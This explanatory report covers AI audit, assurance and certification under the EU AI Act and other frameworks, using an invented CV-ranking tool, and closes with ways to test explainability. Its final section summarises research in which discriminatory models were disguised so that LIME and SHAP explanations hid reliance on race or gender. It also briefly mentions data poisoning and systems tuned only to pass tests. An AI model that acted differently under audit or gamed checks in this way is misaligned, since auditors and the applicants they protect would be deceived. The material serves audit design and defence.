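# Standard audits and assurance schemes for AI systems: national frameworks and the EU AI Act

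## What do audit, assurance, certification and conformity assessment mean for an AI system?

An AI audit is a systematic, documented examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. It is one of several practices, much older than AI, in which a maker, a buyer or an outside examiner checks whether a product or an organisation does what it should and reports the result to people who cannot check for themselves. In the European Union, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024, will oblige the makers of certain AI systems to show that these systems meet legal requirements before selling them.

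Hiring is a common example of why people want such checks. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview notes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision. This makes it hard to tell whether a rejected applicant was unfairly disadvantaged.

In an invented example, a software company in one EU country sells a tool that ranks job applications. The tool scores each applicant by comparing their CV with the job description and with records of past hiring. A retail chain buys the tool to fill posts in its shops, and its recruiters see the five highest scorers first. Applicants see only the outcome of their application. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority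 in a professional activity.

### Four words for checking

Assurance is the broadest term. The OECD's *Introduction to AI Assurance* (2026), a summary of British government guidance from 2024, describes it as a way to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems. Its techniques range from risk assessments and audits to formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets a specification. Some techniques have no pass mark, such as an impact assessment, in which the chain could set out in advance what the tool may do to applicants.

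Assurance also covers the supply chain behind the finished product. The UK government's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) compares this to a supermarket ready meal, for which the shop and the customer both rely on earlier checks at the factory and on the farm. Similarly, the ranking tool's provider may have built it on another company's language model and bought the training CVs from yet another supplier.

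An audit is a stricter form of assurance. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary published by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. Someone has to define those requirements before the audit begins. An auditor can therefore answer "Is the ranking tool fair?" only once the provider, the chain or a legislator has stated what counts as fair, for example a maximum gap between the shares of men and women who reach the shortlist.

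The UK government has noted that people use "audit" for two different activities. In a compliance audit, which grew out of checking financial accounts, the auditor reads records and compares them with rules. In a bias audit, which comes from research on discrimination, the auditor feeds inputs into the system and observes the outputs. For instance, the auditor might submit two equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name. The provider of a CV-ranking tool could truthfully advertise it as "audited" after either exercise, so a buyer learns little from the word unless the provider also states what the auditor examined and against which requirements.

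Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. ISO/IEC use it as an umbrella term for testing, inspection, certification and other activities, and the object can be a product, a process, a set of data, an organisation or even a claim. The result can also be negative, showing that the object does not meet the requirements. The ISO/IEC vocabulary distinguishes two ways of confirming a claim. An examiner can verify a claim about results that already exist, such as a hiring tool provider's report that last year's tests found no gap between men and women. If the provider promises that the tool will suit the hiring of warehouse staff, the examiner can only validate the claim, which means confirming that it is plausible for that intended use. The AI Act uses "conformity assessment" more narrowly, to mean the procedure for showing that a high-risk system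 meets the Act's own requirements.

Certification adds a written statement by an independent body that a product, process or management system meets stated requirements. An audit report can contain many pages of good and bad findings, while a certificate confirms only that the requirements are met within a stated scope. The chain's purchasing department may see only the certificate. How useful the certificate is as evidence depends on what the requirements cover. For example, a certificate that the ranking tool stores CVs securely is not evidence of how it ranks them.

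### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC classify these activities by the assessor's relationship to what is being assessed. A provider that tests its own tool is carrying out a first-party activity. The activity is still first-party if the provider hires a consultancy to do the work on its behalf and under its control, so an "external" audit is not necessarily independent.

A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the object being assessed. The retail chain is one when it tests the tool on old applications before signing the contract. The vocabulary also counts consumer groups and regulators who apply consumer protection laws as second parties, which may surprise readers who think of regulators as neutral.

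A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the tool. Independence here means freedom from another's control or authority, so a certifier funded by its clients' fees can still qualify. ISO/IEC treat impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome, as a separate property, and a buyer has reason to ask about both.

Independence also limits what an assessor knows. The provider has the training data and the design history, and the chain knows who applied and whom it hired. An outsider starts with none of this information and depends on what the other two hand over. A first-party assessment can therefore be better informed, even though outsiders have less reason to believe it.

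### Checking the organisation and checking the product

An assessor can examine the ranking tool or the way the provider runs its business. The second kind of examination covers the provider's management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to pursue an aim such as quality or information security. Under the AI Act, a quality management system is the set of documented policies and procedures a provider uses to keep its products in line with requirements.

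CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report by two of the European standards organisations, lists one standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO/IEC 17021-1) and another for bodies that certify products, processes or services (ISO/IEC 17065). It identifies ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred standard for independent assessment of high-risk AI systems.

Suppose an auditor visits the provider to examine its quality management system. The provider passes on testing for sex differences because it has a written procedure requiring staff to test every new version of the tool for them, and signed records that staff did so. The current version may still rank women lower. The procedure may tolerate a large gap, the test CVs may look nothing like the applications that reach the retail chain, and the auditor may have read the records without running the tool. The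 auditor has established that the provider works in an orderly way, which makes a good product more likely but does not show that this product is good.

EU law also separates the assessment of an AI system from that of the quality management system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, rewrote the rule for AI in products such as medical devices. Under this rule, the assessment must cover the requirements for the AI system, and the quality management system must also be assessed.

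Evidence about a provider's procedures helps to cover what product tests miss, though it cannot replace them. CEN and CENELEC recall that under the EU's former medical device rules, assessors expected makers of software devices to run a full quality assurance system because nobody can test software exhaustively. A test of the ranking tool covers only a sample of the unlimited variety of CVs it can receive, and the provider may retrain the tool a month later.

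### Accreditation

Accreditation is official confirmation that a body is competent to test, audit or certify. In the EU, a national accreditation body gives it. CEN and CENELEC describe the arrangement as a chain of five levels. At level one, the accreditation body must itself follow a standard, ISO/IEC 17011. It then examines whether a certifier has the competence for the activities it offers (level two), carries them out according to the standard for that type of activity (level three), and respects any extra rules for the field (level four). Level five concerns the object being assessed, here the ranking tool or its provider's management system. Accreditation always covers specific activities, so accreditation to certify information security management does not show that a body can judge a hiring tool. No accreditation is a finding about a particular tool. Accreditation also differs from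 notified body status. A notified body is an independent assessor that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments under EU law.

### The EU product-law model

The AI Act takes a model that the EU has long used for physical goods, such as toys and lifts, and applies it to software. The model broadly has four steps.

1. **The law states essential requirements.** These fix the result and leave the technique open. For high-risk AI systems they deal with risks such as bias, poor accuracy, lack of transparency and vulnerability to attack.
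2. **Standards supply the technical detail.** At the Commission's request the European standards organisations write harmonised standards. Once the Official Journal carries the reference of such a standard and the provider has applied it, the law presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. This is the presumption of conformity. Providers may take another route, but then they have to show without that help that their solution is good enough.
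3. **The provider or a notified body assesses the system.** EU legislators choose from a common menu of procedures, which CEN and CENELEC set out in full. At one end the manufacturer alone ensures conformity, and at the other a notified body verifies every single product.
4. **The provider declares conformity and affixes the CE mark.** The system may then go on sale throughout the EU, and national market surveillance authorities can check it afterwards.

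For the ranking tool, the third step is internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system. In 2026 the European Union added to the Act a list of codes that define what notified bodies may assess, and biometric systems are the only Annex III uses it includes. The CE mark on the ranking tool will therefore mean that its provider has examined it and takes legal responsibility for the result, but not that an outsider has examined it. When a notified body has taken part in the procedure, its identification number follows the mark, so buyers can see the difference.

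### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

All this applies in full only to high-risk AI systems. *AI Act Update* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, summarises the two ways a system can fall into that class. The first is through Annex I of the Act, which lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that must undergo third-party assessment under one of those laws. The second is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring and employment.

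The 2026 amendments narrowed the first route. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only shortens the wait for a lift falls outside the definition, unless its failure would endanger someone. The European Union also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I. The AI Act itself hardly applies to products listed there, and machinery law is to adopt equivalent requirements.

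The ranking tool falls under Annex III, point 4(a), on recruitment and selection. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives a very similar example, a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters, who may override it. The Commission classes that tool as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision and could lower the ranking of candidates of a certain gender or with disabilities. The provider therefore cannot avoid the rules just because a human makes the final choice.

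Annex III has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives as examples software that only schedules interviews, or that sorts the information in CVs into a database for recruiters to search. The draft is a consultation text, so details may still change. Moving from sorting CVs to ranking applicants is a small technical step, but it changes the system's legal class. Under Article 6, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the exception does not apply to any Annex III system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for instance to predict performance at work, and computing a score from a CV seems to be a clear example.

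The rules for high-risk systems under Annex III, which include the ranking tool, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for systems under Annex I apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines. According to its preamble, standards and guidance were late, as were the national authorities that are to supervise the system, and without them providers would have faced higher costs than the legislators thought justified. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the standards organisations missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025.

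The date on which a provider first sells a system also matters. If the software company lawfully puts the ranking tool on the market before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant change to the design brings in all the obligations, including conformity assessment. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That deadline does not protect the retail chain's applicants, because the chain is a private employer.

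## What should a standard audit framework for AI applications cover?

Most legal requirements for AI systems are too general for an auditor to check directly. For example, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Before an auditor can check this, someone has to decide what counts as effective oversight of the particular system. An audit framework is a reusable set of such decisions, or at least of instructions for making them.

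### From a legal aim to a verdict

An auditable requirement has six parts. Human oversight of the ranking tool shows how they fit together. The example's trial and figures are invented, but its legal wording comes from *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

1. The aim comes from a law or an ethical principle. Under Article 14, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Here the risk is that the tool unfairly costs someone a job.
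2. The sub-requirement narrows the aim to something specific. Article 14(4) lists several abilities that overseers need. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and to override that output. For the ranking tool, this means that recruiters notice a clearly wrong ranking and depart from it.
3. The measurable criterion turns the sub-requirement into a quantity. Testers plant an obviously unqualified applicant among the five highest scorers and count how often recruiters reject that person.
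4. The evidence is whatever the auditor collects to establish that quantity. It includes the records of the trial, the tool's logs of how often recruiters overrode it in real use, and the instructions they received.
5. The pass threshold fixes how good the result has to be. Before the trial, the provider decides that recruiters must catch at least 80% of the planted errors.
6. The judge decides whether the evidence meets the threshold. For the ranking tool the AI Act leaves this to the provider, though the retail chain could hire an outside auditor to repeat the trial.

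An auditor who skips the third part may confirm only that the tool has an override button, without checking whether recruiters ever use it. A provider that sets the pass threshold after seeing the results can choose one that any result would pass. Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act prevents this by requiring tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

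A threshold also has to allow for chance. If recruiters catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the observed rate is 90%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with that result, runs from about 79% to 96%, so the true rate could be just below the required 80%. If they catch 450 of 500, the interval narrows to about 87% to 92%, provided the cases are independent of each other. The provider should therefore set the sample size in advance too.

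### Records that make an audit possible

Auditors can collect only evidence that someone has kept, so the *Australian Government AI technical standard* covers audit preparation throughout a system's life. Australia's federal Digital Transformation Agency wrote it for other government bodies. Its 42 statements set out what agencies need to do, from design to decommissioning. Each statement has one or more criteria, which are either required or recommended. Explanatory notes suggest ways to meet the criteria, but they are not mandatory unless the standard specifies otherwise.

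The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4*, on auditing, contains three required criteria. Criterion 9 is end-to-end auditability, the ability to trace and inspect the decisions and processes in a system's life. Its notes suggest logging who changed the system, on what authority and why, along with the system's version. Criterion 10 requires ongoing checks on data. According to the notes, these should cover data quality, how the agency evaluated the data for bias, and controls against data poisoning, which is tampering with training data so that the model misbehaves. Criterion 11 requires checks on the model, and these should cover reproducibility, false or misleading outputs, bias, explainability and tampering with the model itself.

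Criterion 9 requires auditability, but the advice to keep auditors independent and free of conflicts of interest appears only in a note on what auditability "may include". An agency could apparently meet the criterion by keeping good logs, even if nobody outside its own project team ever reviews them.

The standard gives agencies aims, sub-requirements and possible measures for an oversight audit, but no pass marks, so they have to set the threshold themselves. Statement 12 lets agencies choose metrics suited to their system, and its notes warn that relying on a single metric can create false confidence. For cooperation between people and machines, the notes suggest measuring reaction time when a person has to take control, or counting interventions. Criterion 97 requires agencies to test human oversight and control.

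How fully each statement applies also depends on who built the system. If an Australian agency bought a ranking tool that its supplier runs, the statements on design, monitoring and auditing would apply in full. Those on data, training, evaluation, integration and deployment would apply conditionally, because the agency may need the supplier's agreement to carry them out. For example, the agency would struggle to meet a requirement to check training data for poisoning if it had never seen the data.

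The ranking tool's provider would face a similar problem if it built the tool on another company's language model. Article 25(4), as amended in 2026, requires the provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act.

### Controls and tests

The Australian standard follows Australian law and policy. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's legal requirements down into specific checks. The researchers, from institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, first sorted the Act's scattered obligations under eleven headings. Seven are the principles in the EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, which are not binding and are used here only to organise the obligations. The other four, which the principles cover only in part, are quality management,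 risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping.

They then split the headings into 48 sub-requirements and looked for an accepted way to check each one. They drew mainly on international standards, a manual for AI auditors and data protection law, and used research papers where these gave too little technical detail. This produced 66 verification activities. Each is either a control, which checks procedures, documents and safeguards, or a test of how the system behaves. Each has one or more targets, which can be the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product. The table gives an extract in simplified wording.

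| Requirement | Sub-requirement | Verification activity | Type | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Human in the loop | Confirm that an operator can take control at any time | Control | Processes, final product |
| Robustness and safety (Article 15) | Robustness to attacks | Examine whether the provider runs adversarial tests | Test | Processes, final product |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Data provenance | Confirm that logs record changes to the data | Control | Data, processes |
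| Fairness (Articles 10 and 27) | Fairness in algorithms | Verify that the provider applies fairness metrics across protected groups | Test | Data, model, processes |
| Accountability (Articles 12 and 17) | Auditability | Verify that the provider keeps and reviews tamper-evident logs | Control | Processes |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Monitoring data after release | Check continuously for anomalies and new hazards | Test | Final product |

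Of the 66 activities, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests. All seven on human oversight are controls, so an auditor who followed the mapping would confirm that recruiters can override the ranking tool but would not run the trial with planted errors. Several of the tests only check whether the provider has done any testing. For example, the auditor examines whether adversarial tests take place, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses, but the mapping does not specify what result the system has to achieve.

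The 66 activities also do not mention data poisoning, although adversarial tests and records of where data came from would cover parts of the problem. Article 15(5) of the Act, which the data protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, names data poisoning among the attacks that providers must guard against where appropriate.

Buscemi and colleagues applied the mapping to a system at the Swedish vehicle maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. They linked most of the activities to something in the project. Some entries describe finished work, such as tests with synthetic attacks, while others describe what the team should do, such as watching for changes in network traffic. The fairness entry on bias in data describes how the developers balanced the attack data, which has little to do with discrimination between people. The case suggests that the mapping can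 organise a project's evidence. It does not show whether two auditors would agree on a verdict, because the exercise did not include one.

### Grading a whole system

A buyer with 66 separate findings still needs an overall rating, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for reaching one. The team, at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, designed the method mainly for outside assessors, who have fewer conflicts of interest than a system's makers. The team prefers the word "assurance" to "audit" because the work covers how people built a system as well as what it does, continues throughout the system's life and aims to improve it.

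The assessor works with four documents. A responsibility matrix lists the groups involved, from the leaders who set an organisation's goals to the people the system affects, and shows how involved each should be at each stage. An interview guide contains questions for each group. A maturity matrix describes four levels of practice ("lagging", "basic", "intermediate" and "industry-leading") for 41 topics. The assessor grades each topic once for the process, using the interviews, and once for the outcome, using data, code, models and records. The fourth document is a report template.

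For instance, a team is "lagging" on monitoring if it has not thought about how to monitor its system. A team at the top level has planned how to monitor every critical aspect, from data quality to wider effects, and intends to interview users and affected people regularly.

A single lagging topic limits the whole system to the second of four overall ratings, however good the rest is, so an accurate ranking tool with no monitoring plan would do badly. If the assessor cannot grade a topic for lack of access, the system gets the lowest rating, "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This protects buyers from providers that share only their most favourable records. The highest rating requires at least "intermediate" on every topic.

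The researchers tried the framework on two real systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already withdrawn it. The other, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second, for one to two hours each. They used the first trial to write the maturity matrix and fill gaps in the interview guide, so only the second trial came close to testing the finished method.

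The interviews revealed problems that a test of the software alone would probably have missed. Managers had pushed for the document tool with little evidence that it was technically feasible. Its developers had not consulted the intended users enough and were, in the designer's words, "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing system wanted concrete information on its effects but could find none. Both projects had also lost knowledge as staff left, and the housing system had passed through three teams.

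Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance then commented on the framework after a short presentation. Most considered it comprehensive and expected experienced assessors to learn it easily. But one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Another found the framework too general, and three expected errors, partly because assessors would judge inconsistently.

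These results support only a modest conclusion. Kim and colleagues did not collect data, models, performance figures or documents in either trial, so they tested the interviews but not the half of the framework that deals with outcomes. They also did not speak to anyone who needed housing or compare their method with another. The accounting firm PwC sponsors one of the study's funders, a research centre at the university, and large accounting firms stand to gain from a market in third-party assurance.

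### A common list

The three frameworks and Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act overlap enough to yield ten areas that a standard audit should cover.

| Area | What an auditor would ask about the ranking tool | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | For which jobs and applicants is the tool intended? | Articles 8 and 13 |
| Risk management | Whom could the tool harm, and what has the provider done about it? | Article 9 |
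| Data | Do the training CVs resemble the applications that the chain receives? | Article 10 |
| Accuracy and robustness | How often do suitable applicants reach the top five, even with unusual CVs? | Article 15 |
| Explainability | Can a recruiter find out why an applicant scored low? | Article 13 |
| Bias | Do equally qualified men and women do equally well? | Article 10 |
| Security | Could an outsider tamper with the tool or its training data? | Article 15 |
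| Human oversight | Do recruiters catch and correct wrong rankings? | Article 14 |
| Logging | Can the auditor reconstruct how the tool ranked an applicant in March? | Article 12 |
| Monitoring after release | Would the provider notice if the rankings became worse? | Articles 9 and 72 |

An audit should first establish the system's purpose, because the answers to its other questions depend on it. A tool that ranks shop assistants well may rank accountants badly, and under Article 8 of the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose affects what compliance requires. Under Article 11, the provider must also show in technical documentation that the system meets all of these requirements.

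The frameworks do not cover every area equally. None of the 41 topics in the Carnegie Mellon matrix is devoted to bias, security or human oversight, although the interview guide includes a question about how the model performs across different groups. An assessor who relied on that matrix alone could give the ranking tool a high rating without testing how it withstands attacks.

An older and wider survey supports most of the list. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 50 assurance documents for the American research organisation MITRE and identified 11 categories containing 66 specific needs. (The match with the numbers in the Luxembourg and Swedish mapping is a coincidence.) The categories include safety, security, accountability, interpretability, equity and privacy, though for the ranking tool privacy is mainly a matter for data protection law.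 The documents often defined terms inconsistently or not at all. A standard framework therefore needs its own glossary, or two auditors may both report that a tool is "robust" and mean different things.

### Fixed thresholds or judgement case by case

The frameworks agree more on which topics to assess than on what to conclude about them. They also differ on whether to assess the choice to use AI at all. The Australian standard requires agencies to compare AI with non-AI alternatives, and the Carnegie Mellon matrix also covers alternatives. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act contain no such step. Under Article 9(3), risk management deals only with risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The ranking tool's provider therefore does not have to show that using the tool is better than having recruiters read the CVs.

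The sources also differ on who should judge an AI system. The Carnegie Mellon team wants an outside assessor, while the Australian standard makes the agency accountable for meeting it. Both providers and outside assessors can use the mapping by Buscemi and colleagues.

Thresholds are harder to settle. None of the three frameworks sets a number that every system must reach. The Carnegie Mellon matrix comes closest because it applies the same levels to all systems, but it defines them in words. A team that has engaged "some" of the relevant stakeholders is at the basic level, and one that has engaged "most" of them may be at the intermediate level. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It also requires that the risk remaining after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable", but Article 9(5) does not specify who makes that judgment.

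The main arguments for fixed thresholds are comparability and trust. With a common pass mark, the retail chain could compare two ranking tools, and two auditors with the same evidence should reach the same verdict. Buscemi and colleagues warn that the same legal obligation may otherwise lead to very different checks in different organisations and countries. A provider that sets its own pass mark also has a commercial reason to set it low, and applicants have no say in it.

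The argument for using judgement rather than fixed numbers is that the right number depends on how much harm an error does and to whom. The Digital Transformation Agency contrasts a security system that misses a cyberattack with one that flags a legitimate user as a threat. If the ranking tool places an unsuitable person in the top five, a recruiter loses a few minutes, but if it ranks a suitable one too low, that person may miss out on a job. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these errors. Fixed numbers also become outdated as technology improves, and providers may tune their systems to pass the test without making them better at the job.

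A common pass mark is also useless unless providers measure performance the same way. If one provider tests its tool on tidy sample CVs and another on real applications, "90% accurate" means something different for each. Article 15(2) tasks the Commission with encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods, which are needed before anyone can set a sensible pass mark.

The AI Act takes a middle course by letting the provider choose the threshold but requiring it to be set before testing. Someone else must be able to check when it was set, or the provider could change it to suit the results. The provider should therefore record the threshold, its date and the reasons for it in a way that makes any later change detectable. A provider can still choose a threshold that is too lenient. For a narrow use such as ranking CVs, a sensible next step would be a shared test method with a minimum threshold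 that providers may raise but not lower. The uses of AI systems in general vary too much for a single minimum to make sense.

### What the audit report should disclose

The Carnegie Mellon template provides a good starting point. It has places for the system and the date of the review, the roles of the people interviewed, the material examined, the assessor's independence, the ratings and the recommendations. Articles 13 and 15 add facts that providers of high-risk systems must in any case give to deployers, such as the level of accuracy and the circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups. The weaknesses discussed above call for a few more items. A standard report on the ranking tool should therefore state:

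- the version examined, its intended purpose and anything outside the scope of the audit
- who carried out the audit, who paid for it and what other business the auditor has with the provider
- each requirement with its criterion and threshold, including who set the threshold, when and why
- which findings come from documents or interviews and which come from tests that the auditor ran
- the size and origin of the test data, and the margin of error of each result
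- results for different groups of applicants, and conditions under which the tool performs worse
- what the auditor could not examine, and the reason
- failures, recommendations and the changes to the tool that would make a new audit necessary.

Without the item on tests, an audit report could list "the provider has a procedure for human oversight" and "recruiters caught 450 of 500 planted errors" under the same heading, with the same tick.

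The report should also reach the right readers. The information required by Article 13 goes to deployers, so the retail chain would receive it but its applicants would not. The notes to the Australian standard link publishing audit results to public accountability and trust, but do not make publication compulsory. Kim and colleagues suggest studying whether regular publication would discourage organisations from being assessed only for show. A provider may have good reasons to withhold source code or real people's CVs, but those reasons do not apply to the thresholds it chose or how far its tool met them.

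## How can an auditor test whether an AI system is explainable?

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) defines explainability as the property of an AI system that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". By this definition, a tool that ranks job applicants can be explainable to the engineers who built it but not to recruiters or applicants, so an auditor has to name the audience before testing.

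The specification gives guidance on which methods suit which purpose. It is not a harmonised standard, so a provider that follows it gains no presumption of conformity. The European standards on transparency and human oversight are still drafts.

### What the AI Act requires

"Explainability" can mean documentation of how a system works, an explanation of one output, or a person's ability to understand and contest a decision. The AI Act covers these in different articles.

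According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider must design the ranking tool so that the retail chain can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use, but these need to describe the tool's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A tool without any explanation feature could therefore comply if recruiters can interpret its scores in another way.

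An explanation of one output matters most to the recruiter who has to accept or override a ranking. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists the abilities overseers need, including the ability to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools and methods. The Act lets the provider choose those tools.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, except critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can restrict the right, and it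 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

None of these articles requires a model simple enough for a person to read, a particular explanation method or the release of source code. They also don't set a test for whether an explanation is correct. Article 86 sets no deadline for the chain's reply and gives no right to a new decision. It also places the duty to explain on a company that did not build the tool and may know little about how it works.

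It is unclear who can use Article 86 today. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The 2026 amendments did not postpone Article 86, but they did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The exemption for unchanged older systems may limit the right further, because its wording covers operators in general, including deployers such as the chain. If the tool is exempt, an applicant whom the chain rejects in 2028 may therefore have no right under Article 86.

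Data protection law already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it applied but does not have to disclose the algorithm, according to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025*. How much this right helps the chain's applicants depends on how much the recruiters really decide for themselves.

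### Two ways to explain one score

Feature attribution divides a score among the features of the input, such as an applicant's experience and qualifications. A common method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a team among its players. The credit for feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

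Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, *S* is any group of features without *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the model has only the features in *S*. The bracket gives how much adding feature *i* to the group changes the score. The fraction weights each group so that the result is the average contribution of *i* over every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose feature A is shop experience and feature B is a till-training certificate. The ranking tool gives a score of 0.40 with neither, 0.60 with A alone, 0.50 with B alone and 0.90 with both. With two features there are only two orders:

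- A adds 0.20 if it comes first (0.40 to 0.60) and 0.40 if it comes second (0.50 to 0.90). Its credit is the average, 0.30.
- B adds 0.10 if it comes first (0.40 to 0.50) and 0.30 if it comes second (0.60 to 0.90). Its credit is 0.20.

The credits add up to 0.50, the difference between 0.40 and 0.90. An applicant with both features who lost A would fall from 0.90 to 0.50, a drop of 0.40, because the two features together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. Recruiters could misread A's credit of 0.30 as the size of that drop.

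The calculation also depends on what "without A" means. A model usually needs a value for every feature, so the method fills the gap with values from a background group, such as other applicants. A different background group can give different credits, so an audit report should state which one the provider used. Twenty features form more than a million groups of features, so software such as SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample. A related method, LIME, makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each and fits a simple formula to the results.

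A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have produced a different outcome, such as "With one more year of shop experience, you would have been among the top five." Applicants can understand this without mathematics, and an auditor can check it by submitting the altered CV. But many changes may lead to the same outcome, and the provider chooses which to show. A counterfactual can also be true but useless, for instance if it tells applicants they should have started work ten years earlier. In a ranking, it holds only if the other applicants stay the same.

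### Four tests of an explanation

The first test measures fidelity, or how well the explanation matches the model. LIME's simple formula predicts a score for each altered CV, and the auditor can compare these predictions with the tool's actual scores. The comparison should include real applications, because a formula that fits the altered CVs may not fit real ones. The auditor can also remove the feature that the explanation ranks highest and, separately, one picked at random. If removing the top-ranked feature lowers the score no more than removing the random one, the explanation has probably named the wrong feature. The drop need not equal the Shapley value, as the example of A shows.

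To test whether explanations are stable, the auditor makes a trivial change, such as reordering the hobbies on a CV, and confirms that the score stays the same. The explanation should then stay nearly the same too. It is also worth rerunning the explanation method on an unchanged CV, because methods that rely on random samples can give different answers each time. Stability alone proves little, because a program that printed "relevant experience" for every applicant would also be stable.

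An auditor can test whether explanations reflect a model's reasons by replacing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones. A CV-screening tool would then score CVs arbitrarily, so its explanations should change too. If they still highlight relevant experience, they reflect the CV or the explanation method rather than the model's reasons. The test requires access to the weights, which even the provider may lack if it built the tool on another company's language model. It is also only a minimum check, because explanations that do change may still be wrong.

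The last test measures whether people decide better with the explanation. The auditor can extend the planted-error trial by randomly assigning recruiters to two groups that see the same rankings and showing explanations to only one group. If recruiters caught 85% of the errors without explanations and 75% with them, the explanations would have made the wrong rankings more convincing. As in the original trial, 50 planted errors per group would be too few to rule out chance. The auditor should also count how often each group rejects correct rankings, because recruiters who reject every ranking would catch every error.

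Asking recruiters whether they like a system's explanations does not replace testing those explanations. A draft of TS 6254 that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment lists confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion among its concerns.

### Explanations that hid race and gender

A provider might also want its explanations to mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely on race or gender, then disguised them so that LIME and SHAP would attribute their decisions to a harmless feature. The disguise exploited the fact that both methods query a model with artificial inputs, which differ from real data.

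The researchers used three real datasets and held back a tenth of each for testing. The table shows how often the explanation ranked one harmless feature as most important instead of the protected attribute.

| Data | Size | Hidden attribute | LIME misled | SHAP misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | 6,172 defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% |
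| German Credit | 1,000 loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The models disguised against LIME made the same decisions as the openly discriminatory ones in every test case. Those disguised against SHAP matched them in 75% to 91% of cases, so disguising them had removed some of their discrimination. SHAP was also harder to fool when the researchers spread the false credit over two harmless features. That tactic worked in 67% of cases in the COMPAS dataset and 71% in the communities dataset.

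These were extreme models, built to deceive, and the German test set contained only about 100 people. The experiment shows that such deception is possible, but not how common it is. It also shows that a stability test is not enough, because LIME's explanations remained just as misleading when Slack and colleagues changed how widely it searched around each case.

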